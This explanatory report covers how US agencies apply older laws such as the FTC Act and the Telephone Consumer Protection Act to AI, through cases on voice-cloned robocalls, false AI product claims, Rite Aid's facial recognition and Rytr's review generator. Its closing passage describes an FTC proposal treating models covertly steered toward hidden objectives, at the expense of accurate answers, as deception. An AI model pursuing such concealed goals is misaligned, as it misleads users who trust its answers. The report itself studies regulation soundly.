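# How Regulators Have Applied Older Laws to AI Systems

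## What does it take to apply an old law to AI?

Some legislatures have passed laws specifically for artificial intelligence, such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024, but regulators have more often applied existing laws, at least so far. A ban on deceptive advertising or on discrimination in lending applies to anyone who does either, and regulators argue that using AI to do it makes no difference. In the United States, federal agencies have relied on existing laws for most of their actions toward AI companies, from warnings to orders to delete a model.

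Regulators can apply old laws to AI because legislatures write in broad terms. When the US Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914, it banned unfair methods of competition in general rather than listing them, because its members expected businesses to keep inventing new ones. It also gave the agency power to investigate and bring cases. In 1938 Congress added a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices," the phrase in Section 5 of the FTC Act on which most of the agency's AI cases rest.

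Lawmakers in 1938 did not anticipate chatbots. To apply a law from that time to one, an agency's lawyers have to find a provision they can rely on against the system or its maker. They also have to satisfy themselves that the provision's wording covers the conduct, that the agency has jurisdiction over this kind of company, and that the statute's remedy is worth having. The agency decides all this first, and a court usually considers it only if someone refuses to settle.

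These are the main US agencies and the statutes they work from:

| Agency | Main statutes | Where AI comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | FTC Act (1914), Section 5 | False claims about AI products; harmful uses of AI on consumers |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Equal Credit Opportunity Act (1974); Consumer Financial Protection Act (2010) | Lending decisions made by algorithm |
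| Justice Department, Civil Rights Division | Fair Housing Act (1968) and other civil rights laws | Tenant screening, among other things |
| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) | Civil Rights Act (1964), Title VII; Americans with Disabilities Act (1990) | Hiring software |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (1938), as amended for devices in 1976 | Diagnostic and other medical software |
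| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act (1966) | Driving software |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Securities Act (1933); Securities Exchange Act (1934) | What companies tell investors about AI |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Telephone Consumer Protection Act (1991) | AI voices in phone calls |

### The instruments, from weakest to strongest

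An agency with a hook still has to choose an instrument, and the choice settles who has to obey.

The weakest way to apply an old law to AI is to issue guidance, such as a policy statement, circular, blog post, or page of questions and answers. In guidance, an agency explains how it interprets the law and therefore what it is likely to sue over. Guidance binds nobody outside the agency, and a new chair can quickly withdraw it.

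A rule binds every company in the class it covers, much as a statute does. But to make one, the agency has to publish a proposal, take public comments and answer them, which can take years. The agency has to go through the same procedure to repeal a rule, though a court can also strike it down or Congress can repeal it.

Investigations are hard to place in this ranking. A civil investigative demand is a compulsory request for documents or testimony, which an agency issues before any lawsuit. It binds only the company that receives it and doesn't determine whether that company broke the law. The company can ask the agency or a court to narrow or cancel the demand, and the agency can drop the matter. Companies still take these demands seriously because they can lead to a case.

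Many cases end in a consent order, a settlement that binds the company that signed it, often for a long time (usually twenty years at the FTC). A company that violates the order can face penalties. But usually no court has ruled on the agency's legal theory, so a competitor that did the same thing can still argue that the theory is wrong. The agency can also reopen the order and change it or set it aside.

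A court judgment binds the parties. If it comes from an appeals court, lower courts in its territory must also follow it in later cases. Undoing a judgment requires a higher court to overturn it or a legislature to rewrite the statute for future cases.

Agencies mix these freely. The FTC's *Programmatic Advances in the Bureau of Consumer Protection* lists the agency's work from June 2021 to January 2025. Its AI section includes a blog series for businesses, a statement that existing telemarketing rules cover AI-generated calls, new rules against impersonation and fake reviews, and orders against individual companies. A later commission could delete the blog posts overnight but would need a formal proceeding to remove the rules.

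### Developers, deployers and frontier models

Who is responsible for an AI system is a separate question. The developer builds the system, and the deployer uses it on customers, workers or the public. When a bank buys a credit-scoring model from the software firm that trained it, the bank is the deployer and the firm is the developer. One company can be both, as when an AI lab runs its own chatbot.

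Older statutes mostly place duties on whoever deals directly with the person the law protects, such as a lender, employer or caller. This makes the deployer of an AI system an easier target for regulators and leaves the developer's legal position less certain. The uncertainty matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Thousands of deployers may build products on one frontier model. A developer may also use a frontier model in-house without releasing it (internal deployment), in which case there may be no customer, borrower or job applicant for an older law to protect.

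### One word in one statute

In February 2024 the FCC, which regulates telephone and broadcast networks, provided an unusually clear example. Congress passed the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 because people were annoyed by machines that called them at home and played a message. The law prohibits calls to a home line "using an artificial or prerecorded voice to deliver a message" unless the person called has given "prior express consent." A parallel ban covers cellphones. There are exceptions for emergencies, and the FCC can grant exemptions. Congress did not define "artificial." In *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), the FCC sought to settle what the word covers now that software can generate speech.

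The FCC had opened an inquiry into the question in November 2023 and had already suggested that cloned voices appeared to fall under the ban. On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, 9,581 calls went out in an imitation of President Biden's voice. The message urged voters to save their vote for November and included "malarkey," one of Biden's favorite words.

The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) reconstructs the operation from subpoenaed emails and an interview with Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind it. Kramer wrote the script, and a street magician he knew made the recording for $150 with software from ElevenLabs, a voice-generation company. Kramer deliberately set the caller ID to the number of a former state party chair who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden.

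The commissioners adopted the ruling unanimously on February 2, twelve days after the calls. The FCC's chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, later described it as part of the agency's response to the calls. The timing fits that description, though the inquiry began two months before the calls.

The FCC's reasoning fills only a few pages. It concluded that a cloned voice is artificial "because a person is not speaking" the words. A federal appeals court had similarly described artificial voices in 2023 as including those that originate with AI. The FCC also drew on its 2020 decision about call centers where a live worker picks which recorded clips to play. The ban covered those calls despite the worker's presence, and by the same logic it covers software that passes for a live agent.

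The FCC accepted that some AI calls might be honest or even welcome, but it did not exempt them from the consent requirement. Congress had found in 1991 that people regard automated calls as a nuisance whatever their content, and requiring consent lets each person choose whether to receive them. No commenter opposed the FCC's conclusion, and 26 state attorneys general had asked for it.

A caller who uses an AI voice needs consent, must identify who is responsible at the start of the message, and in telemarketing must offer a way to opt out. State attorneys general, who can sue under the Act, can now cite the ruling. The ruling is somewhere between guidance and a rule, since the commission voted on it formally and it took effect on release, but it added no new regulation. TCPAWorld's *AI Calls After McLaughlin* (2025) explained that since a Supreme Court decision in June 2025, federal trial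 courts no longer have to follow the FCC's reading of the Act.

The penalties that followed did not fit the ruling neatly. In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million, over one commissioner's dissent. But it did so under a different law, the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which bans faking a caller ID to defraud or cause harm. A violation of that law does not depend on what the call says or whose voice it uses. To set the fine, the FCC started from a base of $1,000 a call, doubled it because the conduct was intentional, egregious and harmful, and multiplied the result by the 3,000 calls that staff had verified.

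Lingo Telecom, the carrier that put the calls on the network, faced a proposed $2 million fine for failing to follow caller ID authentication rules. It settled for $1 million, according to WBUR's *Company that sent AI calls mimicking Biden's voice to N.H. voters* (2024). Inside Global Tech's *FCC fines political consultant $6 million for AI-based deepfake robocalls* (2024) noted that the FCC accused neither Kramer nor Lingo of breaking the 1991 Act. Rosenworcel said in an FCC statement that the actions against Kramer and Lingo concluded the investigation. Neither action was against ElevenLabs, the developer.

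The agency hardly needed the word "artificial" for these calls, because Kramer had sent out a recording and the Act explicitly covers prerecorded voices. The ruling matters more for AI that converses in real time, where there may be no recording.

The League of Women Voters and three people who had received the call did invoke the 1991 Act in a private suit. Kramer never appeared, so the court took the allegations as true. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), a magistrate judge proposed $7,500 for each of the three voters. Only $1,500 of that came from the 1991 Act ($500, tripled for a knowing violation), and the rest from New Hampshire's election laws. The district judge ordered those payments in November 2025. A default judgment is weak authority for any reading of a statute, since nobody argued the other side.

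A state jury had acquitted Kramer of all criminal charges that June. He has refused to pay either the voters or the FCC, according to Insurance Journal's *Political Consultant Whose AI Robocalls Mimicked Biden Defies Court Order* (2025). He may have time before he must pay the FCC. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court upholds FCC's authority to issue non-final forfeiture orders* (2026) explained that, under a June 2026 Supreme Court decision, nobody has to pay an FCC penalty of this kind until the government has won a fresh jury trial.

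The current dispute is about exemptions. Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, has asked the FCC to let political callers use recorded or AI voices on cellphones without consent, which more or less concedes that the ban applies. The group argues that the current rules are outdated and dampen free speech. Swenson (2026), in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, reported that the commission, by then under Republican leadership, had put the request out for comment and could rule before the November 2026 elections. The request was still pending on October 20, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026).

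### The joint statement of April 2023

Ten months before the FCC ruled on the meaning of one word, the heads of the CFPB, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the EEOC and the FTC made a much wider claim. In *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*, Chopra, Clarke and colleagues wrote that existing laws apply to automated systems "just as they apply to other practices." They used "automated systems" broadly, to include ordinary software as well as AI.

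Each agency pointed to things it had already done. The CFPB had issued a circular warning lenders that they could not defend themselves by saying a model was too complex or too new. The Justice Department had told a court that the Fair Housing Act covers algorithmic tenant screening. The EEOC had published a document on disability law and hiring software. Of the actions cited, only the FTC's orders had compelled companies to do anything, by making them destroy algorithms trained on data they should not have collected.

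Chopra and colleagues also noted that a developer does not always know where others will deploy its system, and may design it on wrong assumptions about the people it will affect. Their statement is useful as guidance and as a warning, but it closes with a note that it creates no new rights or obligations and "is not enforceable."

### Reading the law or writing it

Defenders of this approach argue that when a legislature bans deception without listing the ways to deceive, it chooses to cover methods it cannot foresee. By their reasoning, a lender that may not reject people because of their race may not use software to do so either, and an exception for new technology would itself be a policy that nobody enacted. The law firm Goodwin took this view in *FCC confirms AI-generated robocall voices are artificial under the TCPA* (2024), describing the FCC's ruling as clarifying the Act without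 expanding it. Commissioner Geoffrey Starks asked more bluntly, "What is voice cloning, if not the use of an artificial voice?"

Critics answer that a legislature passes a statute to address a particular problem, and that its terms reflect a compromise over that problem. An agency that applies the statute to a different problem is, in their view, making a new compromise without a vote. Companies may get little warning, and the agency can reverse its interpretation after the next election.

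Even the term "artificial voice" is open to dispute. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke questions whether it covers a voice generated from a real person's, and expects challenges. Courts sometimes reject the FCC's reading of this Act. Manatt's *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Are Not "Telephone Calls"* reports that a federal appeals court held in July 2026 that text messages are not "telephone calls" for private do-not-call claims.

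Bills in Congress gave some support to both camps. By the time of the ruling, Starks noted, senators had introduced a bill to ban AI fakes of federal candidates, which suggests they saw a gap in existing law. Another bill would have doubled the penalty for robocalls that use AI to impersonate someone, which suggests its sponsors thought the basic ban already covered those calls.

Much depends on how far an agency has to extend the meaning of the old law's words. The FCC barely had to extend "artificial" to apply it to a synthetic voice. But an agency that wanted to call it "unfair" to release a model after too little testing would have to supply most of the standard itself. The FCC faced a similar limit. It could declare by ruling that AI voices need consent because the Act already contained the consent requirement. When it wanted callers to disclose that a voice was AI-generated, it proposed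 a new rule, and it was still working on AI rules when Donald Trump won the presidency in November 2024.

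## When is selling or using AI deceptive or unfair?

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive practices and unfair ones, and the FTC has to prove different things for each. Deception concerns what a company leads people to believe. A practice can be unfair because of the harm it causes, even if the company says nothing false. Most of the agency's AI cases allege deception, but the unfairness cases matter more to anyone who hopes to use Section 5 against harmful AI, since a company can avoid most deception charges by promising less.

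### The two tests

The FTC (1983) explained its deception test in a letter to a House committee. A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is "material," meaning likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was actually misled.

What counts as reasonable depends on the audience. The FTC expects more of a doctor reading a drug advertisement than of a terminally ill patient reading about a cure. It generally ignores obvious exaggeration, though it once rejected that defense from a company that sold a television antenna as an "electronic miracle." A small-print disclaimer may not be enough to correct a misleading headline.

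Materiality is rarely hard to show in AI cases. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material, reasoning that companies advertise what they think buyers care about. It also treats a factual claim as implying that the seller has a reasonable basis for it. So a company's claim of 99% accuracy can be deceptive if it hasn't tested its model, even if nobody knows the true figure.

The FTC wrote a similar letter about unfairness in 1980, after two senators had asked whether its powers should stop at false advertising. Congress put the core of that letter into the statute in 1994, at 15 U.S.C. 45(n). The FTC may now call a practice unfair only if:

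- it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers,
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves, and
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

Substantial injury usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety. A small loss to each of many people can qualify. Hurt feelings ordinarily don't, although in 1980 the FTC allowed for exceptions in extreme cases. The agency expects consumers to avoid injury by shopping around, so it looks for something that stops them, such as coercion or information withheld by the seller. When it weighs benefits, it is also supposed to consider the burdens of its own remedy, including "reduced incentives to innovation."

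### Claims about AI products

In September 2024 the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a sweep of five cases against companies it accused of using AI, or claims about AI, to deceive people. Three of the companies (Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine) sold online storefronts, promising that AI would help customers earn easy income from them. According to the FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), Ascend took at least $25 million from customers and FBA Machine more than $15 million. All three cases ended with the operators banned from selling business opportunities. The FTC needed no new legal theory to stop these schemes, because only the AI sales pitch was new. The other two cases were against Rytr, a writing tool, and DoNotPay. The FTC later set aside its order against Rytr.

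DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer," and told customers they could use it to "sue for assault without a lawyer." The FTC's case rested mostly on the company's lack of evidence for its claims. Engadget's *DoNotPay 'robot lawyer' fined $193K by the FTC* reports that the FTC accused the company of not testing whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and not retaining any lawyers itself. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. It had to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It can't advertise its service as performing like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

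Other settlements followed the same pattern. The details for Workado and Air AI are as the FTC described them to the Senate.

| Company | Claim | What the FTC alleged | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv Technologies (2024) | AI scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless items | Scanners missed weapons, including a knife later used in a school stabbing | No fine; certain schools could cancel their contracts |
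| IntelliVision (2024) | Facial recognition software trained on millions of faces, with no racial or gender bias | Training images came from about 100,000 people; no adequate evidence on bias | No fine; reliable testing before any such claim |
| accessiBe (2025) | A plug-in makes any website meet accessibility guidelines for disabled users | The plug-in often failed; the company presented paid reviews as independent | $1 million |
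| Workado (2025) | Nearly 99% accuracy at detecting AI-written text | Model worked properly only on academic writing; overall no better than a coin flip | Reliable evidence for any claim of effectiveness |
| Air AI (2026) | "Conversational AI" replaces service staff and, with other services, makes buyers large sums | Buyers did not earn the promised profits or even recover their money | $18 million, partly suspended; ban on marketing business opportunities |

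Apart from Air AI's, these sums are small, in large part because of legal limits on the FTC. The agency generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. In 2021 the Supreme Court also ruled that it could not use the provision it had relied on for four decades to win most refunds for defrauded consumers. The FTC has asked Congress to restore that power. For now it depends largely on slower procedures, other statutes and what companies agree to pay. A company faces a larger threat once it is under a final order, because each violation of the order can bring a penalty of up to $53,088.

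In one deception case, Cox Media Group and two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, told small businesses that a product called Active Listening could use AI to pick up relevant conversations through people's phones and other smart devices and target local ads at them. The FTC said in May 2026 that the service used no voice data and that the firms were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. Cox agreed to pay $880,000 and the other two firms $25,000 each. The orders became final on August 26, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight*.

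The firms had also claimed that consumers had opted in, meaning that people had accepted the terms of service on their apps. The FTC said this was not consent to listening inside the home. It added that if the product had worked as advertised, collecting voice data that way would also have violated Section 5. The agency didn't need that second point to win a settlement, and no court has ruled on it, but it is a warning to anyone who might build a working version.

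States can bring the same kind of case. All fifty have statutes resembling the FTC Act (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025, *Algorithmic UDAP*), and a state attorney general can typically seek injunctions and civil penalties under them. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that used generative AI to summarize patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (how often its software made serious misstatements) of less than one in 100,000. Paxton alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the product's safety.

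Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed to explain what its accuracy figures mean and how it calculates them, and to warn customers about harmful uses that it knows of or should foresee. That remedy suits the problem because an error rate depends heavily on which errors the company calls "severe," and a hospital can make little use of the number until it knows the definition. The buyers were professionals, which shows that a deception case does not require a naive customer.

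### Rite Aid's facial recognition

In December 2023 the FTC applied the unfairness test to Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters and other troublemakers. According to the FTC's complaint (2023), Rite Aid built a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people, often from poor-quality images, and trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible." Cameras then compared the people entering its stores with the list. When the software scored a match above a set threshold, it sent an alert to employees' phones, generally without the score. For most people on the list, Rite Aid instructed employees to approach them, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

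Many of the alerts were obviously wrong. Over five days, one entry on the watchlist set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores, including hundreds in New York and hundreds in Los Angeles. Employees in the Bronx added another entry in May 2020. By July it had set off over 1,000 alerts, more than 99% of them at stores in or near Los Angeles. The FTC gave no overall error rate, which would have been hard to calculate because employees had recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts between December 2019 and July 2020.

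**Substantial injury.** Employees acting on false matches followed customers, searched them, accused them in front of family or coworkers, and ordered them out before they could buy medicine. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. They called the police on a Black woman whom the software had matched to a photo of what employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair." Much of the harm was humiliation, and the FTC said in 1980 that emotional harm ordinarily does not make a practice unfair. But a search, a missed prescription or a visit from the police is more concrete.

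The FTC said that Black, Asian, Latino and women customers were especially likely to suffer. Its evidence was indirect. About 60% of the stores with the system were in areas where white people were not the largest group, compared with about 20% of all Rite Aid stores. Alerts in mainly Black or Asian areas were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores, and low-scoring alerts were more often wrong. Rite Aid had never checked the system's error rates by race or gender, which was one of the FTC's complaints.

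The FTC asserted only briefly that customers could **not reasonably avoid** the injury, but the facts support this part of the test well enough. Rite Aid did not tell customers about the system and instructed employees not to reveal it, and a shopper who doesn't know about it has no reason to go elsewhere.

In its complaint, the FTC gave the least support for its claim that the system's benefits did not outweigh the harm. It asserted this in one sentence, without estimating how much theft the system had prevented or what that was worth to customers. Rite Aid could have challenged this at trial. The FTC's best answer would probably have been that ordinary precautions could have prevented much of the harm while keeping much of the benefit.

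The FTC pointed to many precautions that Rite Aid had not taken. Rite Aid had not assessed the risks to customers; the only risks listed in an internal presentation were media attention and customer acceptance. It had not tested the software or asked its vendors for test results, even though the first vendor had disclaimed any responsibility for misidentification in its contract. It ignored its own standards for photo quality. It gave employees little training and mostly kept no record that they had received any. After launch, it did not properly track false matches. The FTC sued Rite Aid, which had deployed the software, over these failures and did not name either vendor as a defendant.

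The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The FTC also required the company to adopt safeguards for any similar biometric system, including notice to customers, and to stop using the system if it could not control the risks. Rite Aid also had to delete images and algorithms. The company, which was in bankruptcy, paid no fine (Mayer Brown, *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use*, 2023).

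Rite Aid described its facial recognition system as a pilot in a limited number of stores and said it had stopped using it before the FTC began investigating, according to VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid stopped only after learning that press coverage was imminent. Because the company settled, no judge had to decide which account was right or whether the FTC's unfairness theory was sound.

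### Why deception cases continued and unfairness cases ran into trouble

The FTC continued to pursue deception cases against AI companies after the change of administration in January 2025. The commission approved the final DoNotPay order 5–0 on January 16, four days before Donald Trump returned to office. Its new leadership announced the order in February and later included it in a list of the agency's achievements for the Senate. The FTC reached the Workado, Air AI and Cox settlements under Republican leadership. It told senators that it was promoting AI by targeting "bad actors who undermine innovation through deception," in keeping with the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025.

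Both political parties can support these cases partly because the company's own claims set the standard. The FTC held Workado to the accuracy figure that Workado advertised, so it didn't have to decide how accurate an AI detector should be. These cases also benefit honest competitors.

In an unfairness case, the agency has to decide which precautions a company should have taken, which looks much more like regulation. The law firm Locke Lord noted in 2024 that unfairness is also harder to prove. The FTC voted 3–0 against Rite Aid, but all three commissioners at the time were Democrats. When a Republican commission set aside the Rytr order in December 2025, it based its criticism partly on the statutory test. It said the earlier commission had not alleged facts showing that injury was likely and had failed to account for "obvious countervailing benefits." A critic could make the same point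 about benefits against the Rite Aid complaint, although the FTC documented far more injury in that case.

Republicans still accept unfairness as a basis for some cases. In February 2026 the FTC settled a case against Express Scripts, a prescription drug benefit manager, that included two counts of unfair practices. The disagreement is over which practices count as unfair, and it is sharpest where the FTC has treated discrimination as unfair.

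### Can unfairness do what discrimination law cannot?

US discrimination statutes mostly cover particular decisions, such as whether to hire someone, lend to them or rent them a home. Selbst and Barocas (2023), in *Unfair Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the FTC can fill the gaps between those statutes by using its authority over unfair practices. They say this authority covers more areas of commerce, more kinds of company and more kinds of harm, as well as business practices that promote discrimination without being discriminatory themselves. They expect the agency will usually have little difficulty showing that discriminatory AI is unfair.

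The Rite Aid case supports part of the argument. The main federal ban on discrimination in public accommodations lists hotels, restaurants and theaters but not ordinary shops, and the federal law against racial discrimination in contracts requires proof of intent. A customer flagged through careless use of an algorithm would have struggled to win a claim under either law. The FTC's unfairness theory covered that customer, and it would equally have covered a white man whom the software misidentified. But the FTC charged Rite Aid with carelessness about false matches and treated the racial disparity as making the harm worse, so the case doesn't establish that unequal treatment is unfair in itself.

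The agency had made that claim more directly in 2022 against Passport, a group of car dealerships it accused of charging Black and Latino customers more. Gillis and colleagues describe this as the first enforcement action to challenge discrimination as an unfair practice. Fair lending law already applied to Passport's conduct, so the case did little to test whether the ban on unfair practices can reach discrimination that other laws don't cover.

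Noah Phillips, a Republican commissioner, dissented from the theory. He argued that the FTC Act is not an antidiscrimination statute and does not mention disparate impact, the doctrine under which unequal effects can be illegal without proof of intent. The CFPB met similar resistance when it added discrimination to its examination manual under its own power to police unfair practices. A federal court threw out the change in 2023, and the bureau abandoned its appeal in 2025.

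Even where unfairness applies, it may protect people less than disparate impact law does. In a disparate impact case, a company can justify a practice by business need, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve that need. Gillis and colleagues stress that the unfairness test depends instead on whether consumers could have avoided the harm and whether benefits outweigh it. If a lending model lowers interest rates for most borrowers but wrongly rejects more applicants from one racial group, the savings could count in the lender's favor under the unfairness test but have no obvious place in a disparate impact case. So Selbst and Barocas seem right that unfairness covers more companies and situations, but too optimistic about how easily the FTC would win.

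Gillis and colleagues also find that regulators have not settled basic questions, such as what counts as substantial injury in algorithmic lending and how to weigh business benefits against discriminatory harm. Critics therefore object that companies lack fair notice, meaning reasonable warning of what the law forbids. Selbst and Barocas would have the FTC develop standards case by case, as it did for data security, with guidance and published settlements showing companies what to do and what to avoid. Critics can answer that a later commission may disown the theory behind a settlement, as happened with Rytr. They can also point to the Rite Aid case, since the FTC issued its warning about biometric technology in 2023, about three years after the company had stopped using its system. The FTC itself conceded in 1980 that uncertainty over unfairness had been "honestly troublesome for some businesses."

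Courts have only partly accepted this objection. In 2015 a federal appeals court rejected it in a data security case against Wyndham, a hotel company whose systems hackers had breached three times. The court held that Wyndham was entitled to know that its conduct could fall within the statute, but not exactly which security measures the FTC required. That decision binds trial courts in Pennsylvania, where the FTC sued Rite Aid. But in 2018 a different appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because it required a "reasonable" security program without specifying what the company had to do.

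Rite Aid would have made a poor test case for the fair notice objection because it broke its own rules on photo quality, disregarded its vendors' disclaimers and knew about the false matches. The objection is much stronger for a company that tests its system carefully, finds a modest disparity between groups, and can find nothing from the FTC on how large a disparity is too large.

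## Is a model's maker liable for what the model writes?

The FTC held Rite Aid responsible for how it used other companies' software, but did not sue those companies. It did bring a case against a developer, Rytr, over what customers might do with the text its software generated. The agency won a settlement in 2024 and set it aside a year later. In July 2026 it proposed holding developers responsible for how they train their models to answer.

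### Rytr's review writer

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant. In 2024 it offered 43 kinds of writing, from emails to story plots, and subscribers could generate unlimited text for $29 a month. One kind, which Rytr introduced in April 2021, was "Testimonial & Review." A user entered a product name or keywords and chose a tone, and the tool wrote up to three versions of a customer review.

The FTC alleged that the software generated reviews with made-up details. In a Federal Register notice (2024), the agency said these reviews would "almost certainly be false" for anyone who copied and posted them. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) repeats the FTC's usage figures: 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, 114 more than 1,000, and 630 more than 100. But the FTC gave no example of anyone posting one.

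In September 2024 the FTC charged Rytr with giving its users the means to deceive consumers and, separately, with an unfair practice. Rytr, which had already withdrawn its review-generating feature, settled. The final order, from December 2024, banned it from selling any "Review or Testimonial Generation Service" for 20 years, according to Inside Privacy. The two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented.

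### Supplying the means of deception

Rytr had not made a false statement itself, so the FTC could not simply apply its deception test. It relied instead on an older doctrine that a company breaks the law if it gives others the means to deceive consumers. The doctrine goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case about Winsted Hosiery, which had falsely labeled its clothing as wool. Winsted argued that it had fooled nobody, because the shops it sold to knew the labels were false. The Court held it responsible anyway, because the shops' customers did not know.

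*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) reviews the cases that followed. Some involved products with no honest use, such as punchboards custom-made for shops that ran illegal lotteries. In others, a company wrote misleading sales material and passed it to sellers further down the chain, as the organizers of pyramid schemes do. A supplier can also be liable for a product with both honest and dishonest uses, but only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break the law. In 1963 an appeals court held a clockmaker liable on that basis because it had licensed its famous name to a firm that it knew was misleading buyers.

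Ferguson thought Rytr's case fit none of these. He argued that, on the FTC's theory, the makers of pencils and word processors would be breaking the law too. He noted that the FTC had recently dropped a similar provision from its rule against impersonation, after commenters warned that it would make unwitting suppliers liable. The agency then proposed a version that required knowledge.

The pencil comparison is a bit overstated, because a pencil doesn't invent details about a product and the settlement left Rytr free to sell its general writing tools. The FTC had also tried to limit its theory by alleging that the review feature had little or no legitimate use. Ferguson said he might have supported the case if that were true, so the disagreement was partly about the facts, which the FTC had done little to establish.

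### Why the FTC reversed itself

Ferguson became FTC chairman in January 2025. In its AI Action Plan that July, the White House directed the FTC to review both its existing orders and the investigations it had begun under the Biden administration, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. The FTC was to seek to change or set aside any order that unduly burdened AI innovation.

On December 22, 2025, the two remaining commissioners, Ferguson and Mark Meador, voted to set aside the Rytr order. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* (2025) notes that the FTC had reopened an order on its own initiative only a handful of times in 25 years, nearly always to modify it. Rytr consented, so nobody argued for keeping the order and no court reviewed either decision.

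The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* adopted Ferguson's argument about supplying the means of deception. The earlier commission had not alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive marketing, that its tool was inherently deceptive, or that Rytr knew or should have known about deceptive use.

The later commission rejected the unfairness charge for two further reasons. The earlier commission had not alleged facts showing that the feature injured consumers or was likely to. It had also failed to show that the harm outweighed the benefits, since it had itself described the tool as helping people write reviews quickly. Either reason, if correct, would be enough to reject the charge, because the FTC has to prove every part of the unfairness test.

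The commissioners' reasoning about injury is open to challenge. The statute covers practices that are "likely" to cause injury, so the FTC did not strictly need a published review. A subscriber who generated 10,000 reviews between April 2021 and September 2024 would have averaged about eight a day, or nearly three requests a day if each produced three versions. Few people have honest opinions about that many products. Holyoak objected that the FTC had not said how long users took to generate their drafts, but according to Hogan Lovells, the agency had alleged that some generated tens of thousands, including in a single month. When the commissioners set the order aside, they considered these volumes only in assessing what Rytr knew, not whether injury was likely.

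The argument about benefits is stronger. Holyoak pointed out that even an inaccurate draft can help an honest reviewer. Someone reviewing dog shampoo might see a line about shedding, remember that their own dog had started to shed more, and correct the draft to say so. The earlier commission had simply asserted that the feature had no legitimate benefits. A narrower order, such as a limit on how many reviews one account could generate, might have been better because it would have preserved most of the benefit Holyoak described.

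The AI Action Plan gave the commissioners a separate reason, but that reason depended on their legal conclusion. They reasoned that the order burdened innovation because Rytr had not broken the law. If it had, they would have had to weigh that burden against the protection for consumers, which they did not attempt. The plan could determine which orders the FTC reviewed, but it couldn't change what Section 5 prohibits. The legal objections did not depend on the plan, since Ferguson and Holyoak had made them ten months before it existed.

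The FTC is still policing fake reviews. On the day it released Rytr from the order, it sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations of its rule on consumer reviews.

### The companion chatbot study

Rytr's software wrote drafts for someone else to post, but a companion chatbot, which simulates a friend or partner, talks to the consumer directly, so its maker has no dishonest customer in between to blame. In September 2025 the FTC opened a study of these products and sent orders to seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta (which owns Instagram), OpenAI, Snap and xAI.

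The FTC used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it require companies to answer detailed questions in writing. Unlike a civil investigative demand, a 6(b) order doesn't have to be part of an investigation into a suspected violation. The FTC asked how the companies test their chatbots for harm to children and teenagers, make money from users' engagement, enforce age limits and handle what people tell the chatbots. It can publish what it learns, except trade secrets and other confidential information, and use the answers to decide whether to open an investigation. But a 6(b) order can't make a company change its product.

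The study was still under way in December 2025, according to Hogan Lovells. Such studies can take years. The FTC sent out orders in December 2020 for its study of social media and video streaming, and published the report in September 2024. Meanwhile, states have brought their own lawsuits against OpenAI.

### The 2026 proposal on hidden objectives

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on what it calls the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the FTC argues that when AI companies market their products as tools for solving problems, they claim, explicitly or implicitly, that the products give the best answers the technology allows. The FTC says consumers believe this claim, and cites one developer's finding that users accept answers without checking them more than 90% of the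 time. It concludes that a company that deliberately steers its model toward some other goal without telling users is likely to be deceiving them, whatever its motive.

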